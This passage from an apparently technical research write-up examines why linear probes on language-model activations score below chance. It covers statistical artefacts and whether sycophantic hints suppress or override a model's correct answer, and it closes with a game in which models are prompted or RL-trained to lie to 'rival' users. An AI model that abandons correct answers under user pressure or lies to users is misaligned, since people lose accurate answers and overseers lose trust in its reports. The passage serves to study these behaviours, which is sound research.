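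The proofs also assume that the disturbance occurs at the layer the probe reads. Noise that enters earlier passes through nonlinear layers, which may affect the activations for different answers differently. Typing errors that are random in the text can still have a systematic effect by the last layer.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two sentences and disturbed the attention and MLP outputs throughout the network for one of them, either by adding Gaussian noise or by setting a random share of the numbers to zero. They then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model answered perfectly until the disturbance passed a certain strength, and then accuracy declined. Llama-3.1-8B remained at least 95 percent accurate with 46 percent of the numbers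 set to zero. This fits the idea that unrelated noise passing through the network degrades an answer, although the experiment measured the models' own replies rather than a probe's output.

One model, Olmo3.1-32B, did score below chance on a different question, which asked it to identify the disturbed sentence. With weak disturbances it often answered "neither", which counted as wrong. A model's accuracy can therefore fall below chance because it rejects all the listed options. A four-way probe always outputs one of the letters, so this can't explain below-chance probe accuracy.

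### How much information a wrong answer carries

If a two-way probe has 0 percent accuracy, reversing its predictions gives the correct label every time. With four options, knowing that a prediction is wrong rules out only one letter.

Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. With four equally common letters, the correct answer contains 2 bits. Suppose that a probe is 5 percent accurate and spreads its errors evenly, so that each of the three other letters is correct 31.7 percent of the time. The uncertainty that remains after seeing its prediction is

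0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 3 × 0.317 log₂(1/0.317) ≈ 1.79 bits

The prediction therefore carries about 2 − 1.79 = 0.21 bits. The same calculation gives the following values for other accuracies.

| Accuracy with four options | Information about the correct letter |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 5% | 0.21 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

If a probe's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong letters, its predictions carry as much information about the correct letter at 5 percent accuracy as at 50 percent, but far less than at 90 percent. An even spread is the least informative pattern of errors for a given accuracy. If the probe always picked the letter after the correct one, with A following D, its accuracy would be zero and its predictions would carry the full 2 bits.

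After strict erasure, any prediction computed from the activations, whether by a linear or an MLP probe, would have a balanced accuracy of exactly 1/K, apart from sampling error. A score that is truly below chance therefore rules out strict erasure. *MANCE* (2026), which develops a method for removing concepts from activations, trains a new nonlinear probe after each edit and measures how far its accuracy is, in either direction, from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A result 20 points below this baseline counts as just as poor an erasure as one 20 points above.

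The 0.21 bits are also a lower limit on the information about the correct answer that remains in the activations. The activations may contain much more, because the prediction depends only on which of the four scores is highest.

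## Whether the score is really below chance

A probe that is only guessing can score 18 percent on four-option questions, below the 25 percent expected by chance, if one letter is rare in the test set or the test set is small. Some ways of training and testing a probe also push its score below chance when there is nothing to find. Joswin and colleagues' figure of 0.05 holds up against most of these problems, but not all.

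### The baseline depends on the mix of letters

Let π_k be the share of test questions whose correct answer is letter k, and q_k the share on which the probe predicts k. If the predictions carry no information about the answer, the probe correctly predicts k on a share π_k q_k of the questions, and its expected accuracy is

Σ π_k q_k

This sum is 1/K if all K letters are correct equally often or if the probe predicts them equally often. Otherwise, the baseline can lie anywhere between the frequencies of the least common and most common correct letters.

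*Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery*, a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, uses a "proportional chance" criterion, Σ π_k². This is the special case in which the predictions follow the label frequencies π_k. If the four letters are correct on 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the questions, the criterion gives a baseline of 30 percent. A probe that always predicts the rarest letter has a baseline of 10 percent on the same questions.

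Filtering can lower the baseline to zero. Suppose a researcher always hints at B. The hint has to be wrong, so the researcher drops every question whose answer is B and keeps 100 questions for each of the other letters. If the hint moves all the activations toward B by the same amount, the probe answers B every time and scores 0 percent. If six B questions are left in by mistake, it scores 2 percent. In both cases the predictions are useless and the score equals its baseline. The guarantee that a common shift leaves a four-way probe at 25 percent doesn't apply here, because it depends on keeping the questions whose answer is B.

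A confusion matrix, which counts the probe's predictions separately for each correct letter, makes this easy to spot. Joswin and colleagues give no letter counts, but their other numbers make it an unlikely explanation. For uninformative predictions to score 5 percent on the flipped questions, some letter would have to be correct on at most 5 percent of them. In Gemma, the physician's hint overturned about two-thirds of the model's correct answers. If the four letters were equally common among those correct answers, the hint would have had to overturn about 13 percent of the answers with the rare letter and 84 percent of the rest. A probe that always predicted the rare letter would then be right on only about 64 percent of the resisted questions, but the actual probe was almost perfect on them.

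### Choosing questions by the model's answer

The flipped questions raise another baseline problem, because the researchers selected them for the model's wrong answers. Suppose a disturbance makes a model answer 400 four-option questions at random, and a probe always agrees with the model. The probe is right on about 100 questions, which is chance, but on none of the roughly 300 that the model gets wrong. Noise alone can therefore produce a probe accuracy of zero when only the model's wrong answers are kept.

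The proofs about unrelated noise don't cover such a subset, because selecting questions by the outcome makes the disturbance depend on the correct answer.

We can roughly undo the selection for Gemma. If the probe was right on 5 percent of the two-thirds of questions where the answer flipped, and on nearly all of the rest, its overall accuracy was about 37 percent, which is above chance. The score is below chance only within the flipped subset. That subset is still worth studying, since the hint can have replaced the model's answer only where the model followed the hint. But 0.25 is the wrong baseline for it, and the probe's score alone doesn't rule out noise. The logit lens is better evidence because it shows that the physician's hint raised the hinted letter in particular, whereas noise would spread the model's wrong answers over all three wrong letters.

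Kumarappan and Mujoo's scores avoid this problem because they cover all 400 questions. In one condition, their probe got 75 right. If the letters were equally common, guessing would score that low only about 0.2 percent of the time. However, a probe with no information would get about the same score if it nearly always predicted a letter that was correct on 19 percent of the questions. Their other score, 6 out of 400, is much harder to explain this way, because the predicted letter would have to be almost never correct.

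### Sampling error

If a probe guesses on n independent questions with a one-in-four chance each time, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of its accuracy is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

For the three smaller groups of flipped questions in Gemma, this gives the following ranges.

| Source of the hint | Flipped questions | Range of 95% of guessing scores |
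|---|---|---|
| Chief medical resident | 291 | 20–30% |
| Third-year student | 117 | 17–33% |
| First-year student | 68 | 15–35% |

A dip to 18 percent would therefore mean little for either student's hint. A fall to 5 percent would be hard to attribute to guessing even in the smallest group, where guessing would get three or fewer of the 68 questions right about seven times in a million. The physician's hint flipped more questions than any of the other three, so guessing would be even less likely to produce so low a score there.

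Calculating such probabilities exactly is better than using the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred data points. For three correct answers out of 68, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.5 to 9.3 percent, even though accuracy can't be negative.

The binomial calculation also assumes that every question is a fresh piece of evidence, which is false when a test set contains many wordings of the same question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

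1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of prompts per question, and ρ is the correlation between scores on prompts that share a question. With 30 questions in ten wordings each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 prompts give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the range of scores expected from guessing widens from 20–30 percent to about 14–36 percent.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) estimates this dependence from the scores. Its clustered standard error treats each group as a single observation if the scores within it always agree, and reduces to the ordinary formula if they are unrelated. But with only 11 to 20 groups, according to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal 5 percent false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent. Mishra and colleagues handle the dependence by resampling whole medical facts, so that the correct and wrong versions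 of a fact are always sampled together.

No question appears twice in the same medical-hint group, so repeated wordings aren't a problem within a group. But the same questions can appear in several groups and are used at every layer, so agreement between curves for different groups or layers is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Many layers

Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers. If a probe guessed at every layer, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one score fell below its 95 percent range would be 65 percent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real probability is lower, but a single low score is still weak evidence. A strict correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of layers. On 68 questions, a layer's score would then count as below chance only if the probe got five or fewer right, about 7 percent.

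Mishra and colleagues show how much picking the best layer can raise a probe's score. They trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, which should give an AUROC of 0.5. The average over all layers was 0.488, but the best-layer values ranged from 0.497 to 0.622. Picking the lowest-scoring layer could produce equally spurious values below 0.5.

The selection rule also changed the size of a real effect in their experiment. When they picked one layer for its average performance across all four writing styles, changing the style lowered AUROC by 0.080. When they picked the layer using textbook-style text alone, the drop was 0.160.

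Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to choose the crossover layer, rather than picking the layer with the lowest probe score. They defined it as the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. Probe accuracy also remained low after that layer, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the range of guessing scores without a formula. A researcher keeps the probe's predictions fixed, shuffles the correct answers among the questions, and recomputes the accuracy. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of scores to expect if predictions and answers were unrelated.

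*MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies this to a classifier that reads silently spoken digits from brain recordings. The classifier was right on 22.6 percent of 1,000 test items. Shuffling the labels 100,000 times gave a median accuracy of 10.0 percent and a 99th percentile of 12.2 percent. No shuffle reached 22.6 percent, so the p-value was 1 in 100,001. A test for below-chance accuracy works the same way, but counts the shuffles whose accuracy is equal to or lower than the accuracy with the real labels.

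The average accuracy over all possible shuffles is exactly Σ π_k q_k, so the test automatically uses the right baseline. On a test set without B questions, the probe that always answers B scores 0 percent with both the real labels and every shuffle, so the p-value is 1.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes shuffling only the test labels from also shuffling the training labels and training a new classifier each time. Retraining tests whether any classifier can learn to do significantly better or worse than chance from such data, so it is the right test for a refitted probe. For a frozen probe, shuffling the test labels is enough, because the test only needs to show whether the probe's existing predictions are related to the correct answers.

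The shuffling has to preserve the grouping in the data. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018) examines data in which each class contains subgroups, such as several recordings from one person. These subgroups can bias both the accuracy and the test. If each question has ten wordings, a researcher should therefore shuffle answers between questions and give all ten wordings of a question the same new answer.

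An ordinary shuffle of the labels doesn't correct for choosing questions that the model got wrong. On these questions, the correct answer is never the letter the model gave, but the shuffle often assigns that letter as the correct answer. A fairer shuffle would draw each new label from the other three letters. A probe that always predicts the model's answer would then score zero in every shuffle, so its zero on the real labels would no longer look surprising.

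### How cross-validation can push scores below chance

Neuroscientists who decode stimuli from brain scans have been finding unexplained below-chance scores for years. Their data sets are small, so they usually rely on cross-validation. They split the examples into parts called folds, train a classifier on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

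Training and test sets that come from one small pool are not independent. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and predicts the more common training label can be tested on 50 positive and 50 negative examples by holding out one at a time. When the held-out example is positive, the training set has 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative". It makes the opposite mistake for each negative example, so its accuracy is 0 percent.

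Real classifiers can have the same problem when the data contain little signal, because their predictions then stay close to the average training label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested logistic regression on random numbers with random labels. When they held out one example at a time, the average AUROC was 0.23 (standard deviation 0.13 across simulations), where chance is 0.5. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions don't stay as close to the average, both scored 0.48.

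They fix this by removing one randomly chosen training example with the opposite label each time, which keeps the balance of the training set constant. This brought the average for logistic regression back to about 0.5. They also compared the two procedures on 49 public data sets. Several had an AUROC of 0 under the standard procedure, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. The procedures gave similar results where the classifier performed well.

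Equal numbers of each label in every fold don't solve everything, because the values of the features are also linked across folds. Suppose two classes have 12 examples each and their means differ by d. If four examples from each class form the test set, and the means differ by t among those, the difference in the training set is

(12d − 4t) / 8 = 1.5d − 0.5t

If d is close to zero, the training difference has the opposite sign from the test difference, so the classifier learns the wrong direction. An earlier paper by Jamalabadi's group, *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016), attributes many below-chance scores in small samples with weak effects to this dependence. A blog post about the paper illustrates it with 12 simulated examples per class, drawn from normal distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one fold, the test set's class means were in reverse order,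 and the classifier got only one of eight examples right. If d is large, t is nearly always close to d, and the training difference has the correct sign.

### Balanced designs and adjustments made too early

A careful experimental design can create the same problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with conditions A and B in each of four scanner runs. The order is counterbalanced, so A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect on the brain signal, which is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial. Both conditions then average 15 over the four runs.

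If we hold out a run in which A came first, the three remaining runs have values of 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold, so accuracy is 0 percent.

Leaving out two runs with opposite orders restores accuracy to 50 percent. Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50 percent only on average. With four runs, a single experiment has a 3 in 8 chance of scoring 0 percent, a 4 in 8 chance of scoring 75 percent and a 1 in 8 chance of scoring 100 percent. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the complete analysis on the design variables. Here, replacing the brain signal with the trial number also gives 0 percent, which shows that the design produces the below-chance score.

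Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found a related problem when they predicted gender from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, so the researchers used regression to remove the part of each measurement that brain size predicted. When they did this on the whole data set before dividing it into folds, accuracy was significantly below chance in some analyses. The adjustment had left the measurements less correlated with gender than they would be by chance. When the overall correlation is almost zero, a positive correlation in the training set implies a negative one in the test set. The bias disappeared when they ran the regression separately within each fold.

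Ordinary random splits of language-model data can have this problem too. For example, a set of true and false statements might include ten about India, five of them true. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones go into the training set, a probe may learn that "India" suggests truth, but the test set then contains one true statement about India and three false ones. A probe with thousands of dimensions and little real signal can learn many such chance correlations, each of which reverses in the test set. Generating the test statements independently removes this tendency to reverse, and using a much larger data set makes the chance correlations weaker.

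### Anti-learning

Some data sets lead classifiers to do worse than guessing because of the pattern they are meant to learn. This is called anti-learning. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If a linear classifier is trained on three of the four cases, (0,0) false, (1,1) false and (0,1) true, the natural rule is that a case is true when the second input exceeds the first. This rule wrongly labels the missing case, (1,0), as false. The natural rule also gets the missing case wrong if any other case is left out instead.

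In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) tested three synthetic data sets, two of them built from chains of XOR operations. A simple method, naive Bayes, scored 0 percent on all three when they held out one example at a time. A neural network was more than 90 percent accurate with few cross-validation folds but fell well below 50 percent with many.

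The evidence from real data is weaker. Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013), in *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, tried to distinguish two stages of bowel cancer. Average accuracy across five methods and three sets of measurements was 46.7 percent with ten-fold cross-validation and 45.7 percent with five-fold. They got better results by reversing the predictions. But even with all 462 patients in the data set, guessing would score between about 45 and 55 percent in 95 out of 100 tests. The methods also used the same patients, so their agreement is little extra evidence. Sampling error, or the link between training and test sets, could explain these scores without anti-learning.

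### Which problems affect a frozen probe

The simplest case is a frozen probe tested on shifted inputs made from new questions. The table shows which explanations remain possible.

| Possible cause | Can it lower the frozen probe's score? |
|---|---|
| Rare or missing letters in the test set | Yes |
| Selecting questions the model got wrong | Yes |
| Small test set or repeated wordings | Yes, by bad luck |
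| Reporting the lowest of many layers | Yes |
| Training and test sets from one small pool | No, because the test questions are new |
| Counterbalancing disrupted by the folds | No, because there are no folds |
| Adjusting activations before the split | Only if the adjustment also used the test data |
| Anti-learning | Not if the probe works on held-out clean questions |

Joswin and colleagues come close to this case, but they did use cross-validation, dividing the questions into five folds and testing each probe on hinted versions of questions it had not seen in training. They used the same folds to check the probes on clean activations, where the probes did well. A bias strong enough to reverse what the probes had learned would have shown up in that check.

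One small bias could still appear only after the hint. If a disturbance removed all the signal, each probe might predict the most common letter in its training folds, which would be slightly rarer in the test fold. In a two-label example with 500 statements, half of them true, divided at random into five folds, a probe that always predicts the more common training label will average about 46 percent accuracy. An accuracy of 45 percent may therefore mean only that the signal is gone. Sampling error can also produce that score. Even without this bias, it takes about 385 independent statements before 45 percent falls outside the 95 percent range around 50.

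Neither effect comes close to explaining an accuracy of 0.05 on a large set with equally common labels, if the researcher didn't choose the questions based on the model's answers. Every label would still make up a substantial share of each fold, so a probe that always gave the same answer would often be right.

Refitted probes are much more vulnerable because researchers train and test them on the same small group of shifted inputs. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) finds that in typical brain-imaging samples, a cross-validated accuracy has a 5 percent chance of being at least 10 points too high and the same chance of being at least 10 points too low. A probe refitted on the 68 questions where the first-year student's hint flipped the model's answer could easily score at or below chance even if the activations still contained the correct answer.

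## Replacement, suppression, or a rival signal added on top

Suppose a model ignores what a hint means and adds a fixed signal for whichever letter the hint names. If the signal is strong enough, a frozen probe will pick the hinted letter on every question. Its accuracy will be 100 percent if the hints are always right and 25 percent if they are random. If the hints are always wrong, its accuracy will be zero, even though the signal for the correct answer is unchanged.

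A wrong hint depends on the correct answer by design, so the low probe accuracy that Joswin and colleagues found doesn't show whether the hinted letter replaced the correct one. Finding out requires the probe's scores for all four letters.

### Three ways to score zero

In the following example, C is correct and the hint names B. The last two columns show the scores converted to probabilities with the formula that logistic probes use.

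| Change | Scores for A, B, C, D | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 2% | 95% |
| Added rival signal | 0, 6, 4, 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Substitution | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 99% | 0.2% |
| Suppression | 1, 1, −2, 1 | 33% | 1.6% |

The probe never picks C after any of the three changes, so its accuracy is zero each time.

The score for C can fall even if the signal for C hasn't weakened. Because the letters exclude one another, a trained probe tends to lower its scores for A, C and D together when the signal for B is strong. Comparing C with A and D, the letters nobody suggested, is more informative. C leads them by 4 on the clean question and still leads by 4 when a rival signal is added. It ties with them after substitution and trails by 3 after suppression.

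### Two tests

The error share is the proportion of the probe's errors that fall on the hinted letter. It is about one third if the hint doesn't make the probe favor that letter over the other wrong ones. The rank test leaves out the hinted letter and measures how often the correct letter scores highest among the other three. Guessing would also give one third.

| Change | Errors on the hinted letter | Correct letter ranks first among the other three |
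|---|---|---|
| Added rival signal | All | Always |
| Substitution | All | One third of the time |
| Suppression | One third | Never |
| Suppression plus an added rival | All | Never |

Real scores are noisy, so the results would be less extreme. Anyone who has run a frozen probe already has the scores required for both tests. Joswin and colleagues' accuracy figures alone are consistent with every row.

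The error share should cover all the questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, not just the flipped ones. On the flipped questions, the model chose the hinted letter by definition, so a probe that closely tracks the model's output would put nearly all its errors on that letter, whatever the mechanism.

The rank test's baseline of one third holds only if the probe doesn't favour any letter. If it does, shuffling the correct label among the three remaining letters gives a better baseline. Chance results also vary more in smaller samples. On the 68 questions where the first-year student's hint flipped Gemma's answer, guessing would usually put the correct letter first between 22 and 45 percent of the time. On the 291 questions where the chief resident's hint did so, the range is 28 to 39 percent.

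An average can also hide two different effects. If the correct answer stays intact on half the questions and the hint suppresses it on the other half, the correct letter will rank first about 50 percent of the time. That average looks like a moderately weakened signal on every question. Plotting the correct letter's lead over the two unsuggested letters for each question would show the two groups.

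Neither test works with only two options, because every error then falls on the rival answer and no unsuggested letter remains for comparison. If the scores for C and B start at (4, 0), C ends up three points behind whether a rival signal changes them to (4, 7) or suppression changes them to (−2, 1). Yes-or-no probes usually compute only one score, so they can't separate these cases either. This limits what Jayabahu's secret-bit experiment, or any true/false probe, can show about replacement.

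### Why the logit lens doesn't settle it

Using the logit lens, Joswin and colleagues also found that the correct letter's probability falls sharply as the hinted letter's rises. But probabilities must sum to 100 percent, so one letter's probability can fall just because another letter's score rises. In the example, adding a rival signal lowers the probability of C from 95 to 12 percent without changing C's score.

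Wang and colleagues' lens scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 at each layer, could better distinguish these possibilities. In the example, C's score would fall from 1 to 0.67 if a rival signal were added, but to 0 if another answer replaced C. They plotted these scores for the correct letter and the user's letter, and found that the correct letter never gains a strong lead. This is evidence against a fully intact answer, but telling a weakened signal from an absent one requires the curves for the other two letters.

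They also describe a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge after its preference has shifted. To show this, they compare the lens predictions with and without the user's opinion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, rises sharply only in the last layers. But this divergence depends on how much probability the letters have, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that late layers mostly raise the probability of a letter the model has already selected. The second stage could therefore be the same shift becoming more visible, so it is weak evidence for a separate overwriting step.

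### Evidence that hints add a signal

The models' own answers can be used for a rough version of the error-share test. Wang and colleagues recorded how often models gave the correct answer, the user's wrong answer, or one of the other two options. The table shows the results when the opinion came from a self-described beginner ("I") and when the prompt attributed it to a third-person beginner ("they").

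| Model and wording | Correct | User's letter | Other wrong letters | Share of errors on user's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, "I" | 41.7% | 48.7% | 9.6% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "they" | 56.5% | 23.9% | 19.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "I" | 47.5% | 43.0% | 9.5% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "they" | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% | 59% |

All four shares are well above one third, although they include questions the models would have got wrong without any hint. Opinions therefore specifically promote the letter they name, in addition to pushing the correct answer down.

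Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how strong this promotion is. They tested 13 versions of five small model families, reading the probabilities of the option letters with and without a suggestion. A model's lead is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one,

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

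and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model answered correctly into five groups by lead. The push from including "I think the answer is X" in the prompt differed by at most a factor of two or three between groups, while the lead grew several-fold. Models therefore switched often when their lead was small and much less often when it was large. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar split across 56 open models and finds that instruction tuning mainly increases the initial margin in favour of the truth.

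This offers a simple explanation for the difference between Joswin and colleagues' flipped and resisted questions. A hint could add a similar signal to all of them and outweigh the correct answer only where that answer's lead was small. The probe would then fail on the flipped questions and succeed on the resisted ones, even though the hint removed nothing from either.

The push compares only two letters, so it can't show whether B rose or C fell. In the same experiment, models rarely switched to a letter that the suggestion hadn't named, though pure suppression would often cause such switches. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Much of the effect therefore looks like copying a letter from the prompt.

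Research on individual attention heads has found some that suppress an answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tests GPT-2 small on prompts containing a false attribute that conflicts with a fact the model has learned. A few heads strongly promote the false attribute by copying it from the prompt. The heads that favour the fact also attend to the false attribute, but they lower its score instead of raising the score of the true one. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed this. It also found that information about both answers becomes concentrated at the last token position in later layers, with scores that increase from layer to layer. This resembles an added rival signal, though in a simpler task. For sycophancy itself, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion and answer retrieval heads"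 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The idea that a user's suggestion adds a signal of fixed size fits the results less well when the suggestion comes after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues sent "I think the answer is X" as a second message, and the post-trained models changed their answers to 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. The OLMo-2 versions they could test changed even all of the answers they had initially favored most strongly. Replacement of the original answer would explain why its lead stopped mattering, but so would a rival signal larger than any of the leads.

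A user can also object without naming another answer. Yao and colleagues' post-trained models often gave up correct answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", although there was no rival letter to copy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied similar objections in two smaller models. Moving activations along a "truthful" direction made answers more accurate but hardly changed how often Gemma-3-4B gave up a correct one. Moving them along a direction learned from sycophantic replies reduced that rate from 40.7 to 34.4 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7 to 25.0 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Giving in therefore seems to involve more than a weaker signal for the truth. Such an objection would be a useful comparison for the probe experiments, because any drop in the correct letter's score couldn't come from copying a rival.

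### Evidence for suppression

Kumarappan and Mujoo make the most direct case that pressure weakens the original answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. At layer 19 of Llama, they took the 100 features that the jury's wrong statements had changed most and set them to their average values on clean questions. The table shows the effect on 50 questions, compared with passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any features.

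| Features reset | Probability of the jury's answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Features that had risen | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Features that had fallen | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

Restoring the features that had fallen accounted for most of the effect. A second intervention subtracted four times the average difference between activations with and without the jury at layer 25. This lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the correct answer by 10.5. In both interventions, most of the probability taken from the jury's answer went to the other two wrong answers. The paper argues from these results that the jury works mainly by suppression, not by activating a dedicated circuit for sycophancy.

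The four-letter example shows why the destination of the freed probability matters. If an intervention lowers only the score for B, the other letters gain in proportion to the probabilities they already have. The correct answer's share of the gain is then

p(C) / [p(A) + p(C) + p(D)]

The correct answer should receive 96 percent of the freed probability if the hint adds a rival signal, 33 percent if it substitutes one answer for another, and about 2 percent if it both suppresses C and promotes B. In the experiment, the correct answer received 16 percent when both sets of features were reset, which is between the shares expected under suppression and substitution. It received 32 percent after the subtraction, which is almost exactly the share expected under substitution. Both results are far below the 96 percent expected if the correct answer were still intact.

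Ordinary mistakes can't easily explain these low shares. In Wang and colleagues' data, changing "I" to "they" lowered Llama's agreement by 24.8 points, and 10 of those points went to other wrong answers. Some of those 10 points presumably came from questions Llama gets wrong anyway, but Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions where Llama gave the correct answer a probability above 80 percent without the jury.

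But the interventions could explain the shares, because they change much more than the score for B. Passing activations through the autoencoder lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 9.4 points before anyone reset a feature, so general damage also moves probability away from that answer. If the damage left the model guessing, the correct answer would get about a third of the gain, just as it would under substitution.

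Averaging across questions is a further problem. Kumarappan and Mujoo note that some of the labelled features, including several that fell, respond to which letter is correct. Resetting such a feature to its average gives it the same value whether the answer is A or C, and may remove what was left of the correct answer. A feature for the letter B may rise on questions where the jury argues for B and fall on questions where B is correct, so selecting features by their average change would tend to miss it. The small effect of resetting the features that had risen is therefore weak evidence that the jury adds no rival signal.

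The main measure of the jury's success doesn't distinguish replacement from suppression. It records whether the activation at layer 25 is closer to the typical activation for the jury's letter than to the one for the correct letter. Because it compares only these two letters, suppressing the correct letter could by itself count as a success for the jury.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also offers suppression of the known answer as a hypothesis, for models that reason step by step. Probes distinguish the points where a model commits to the user's wrong answer more easily than the points where it commits to the right one. The difference is 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in a fourth. The paper predicts that, if suppression is the cause, the difference should grow with the model's confidence in the correct answer. An added signal for agreement could also produce this difference.

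### Adding and swapping activations

Joswin and colleagues tested whether the effect of a hint could be transferred. For each question whose answer the physician's hint had flipped, they took the activation at the final token position of the crossover layer with the hint present and subtracted the same activation without the hint. Adding this difference to the activation without the hint switched 63 to 82 percent of the answers to the hinted letter, depending on the model.

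The sum reduces to

h_baseline + (h_physician − h_baseline) = h_physician

so the procedure recreates the hinted activation at that position. The result shows that this activation is enough to produce the hinted answer on most of the questions. It doesn't show what happened to the correct one, because (0, 6, 4, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0) would both make the model answer B. The remaining 18 to 37 percent probably needed later layers to read the hint again from earlier positions, which was impossible in a prompt without a hint.

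Wang and colleagues' swaps have the same limitation. They exchanged activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. In Llama, swapping in one direction reduced agreement by 36 percent, and swapping in the other raised it to 47 percent. But they made the swaps at layer 32, Llama's last, where only the final rescaling and unembedding remain, so swapping the activation at the answer position comes close to swapping the answers themselves.

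When Joswin and colleagues instead added the average difference over all questions, it changed at most 7 percent of answers, no more than a random vector did. They conclude that the signal is closely tied to the content of each question. But the hints named different letters on different questions. If each hint adds a signal for its own letter, the average mixes all four signals and raises all four scores by similar amounts. It would then change few answers even if the signal for B were identical on every question.

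Averaging the hint's effect separately by letter could distinguish an added rival signal from substitution. A researcher would average the activation changes the hint caused on questions where it named B and the correct answer was A or D, then subtract this average from the hinted activations on questions whose answer is C. The average contains the signal for B but nothing specific to C. If the hint added a rival signal, the subtraction would change the scores for A, B, C and D from (0, 6, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 4, 0), and the frozen probe would pick C again. If the hint caused substitution, the average would also contain the removal of A or D, so the subtraction would change the scores from (0, 6, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 2), and the probe would pick A or D.

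## Whether the probe read the truth or the answer about to be given

A probe trained on questions the model answers correctly may have learned to read either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give. If it learned the latter, it will score below chance on questions the model gets wrong, whether or not the model still represents the truth. Jayabahu's secret-bit game distinguishes these two possibilities.

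### The secret-bit game

In each trial, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user also supplies a code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the model replies with a single letter. The letters change from trial to trial.

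Jayabahu gives every trial several labels. The table shows three of them for a secret bit of 1 and the code above.

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter it should give comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |

Without the code, the model would answer with the digit itself, and a probe could succeed on ally trials just by detecting the output token. With random codes, the letter carries almost no information about the bit, so any success must come from detecting the truth or the meaning of the answer.

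Jayabahu used two methods to get models to lie to rivals. Some models had system prompts with instructions to lie. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, which gave +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for lying to a rival, and penalized lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. The probes read the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### Why ally trials cannot settle what the probe reads

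On ally trials, the truth and action labels always match. Logistic regression uses only activations and labels, so a "truth probe" and an "action probe" trained on these trials end up with the same weights. Testing on new ally trials can't show which of the two the probe reads, because the labels match there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials, action is always the opposite of truth. Switching from the truth label to the action label reverses the desired order in every pair of trials, which has the same effect on AUROC as flipping the sign of the scores. It follows that

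AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1

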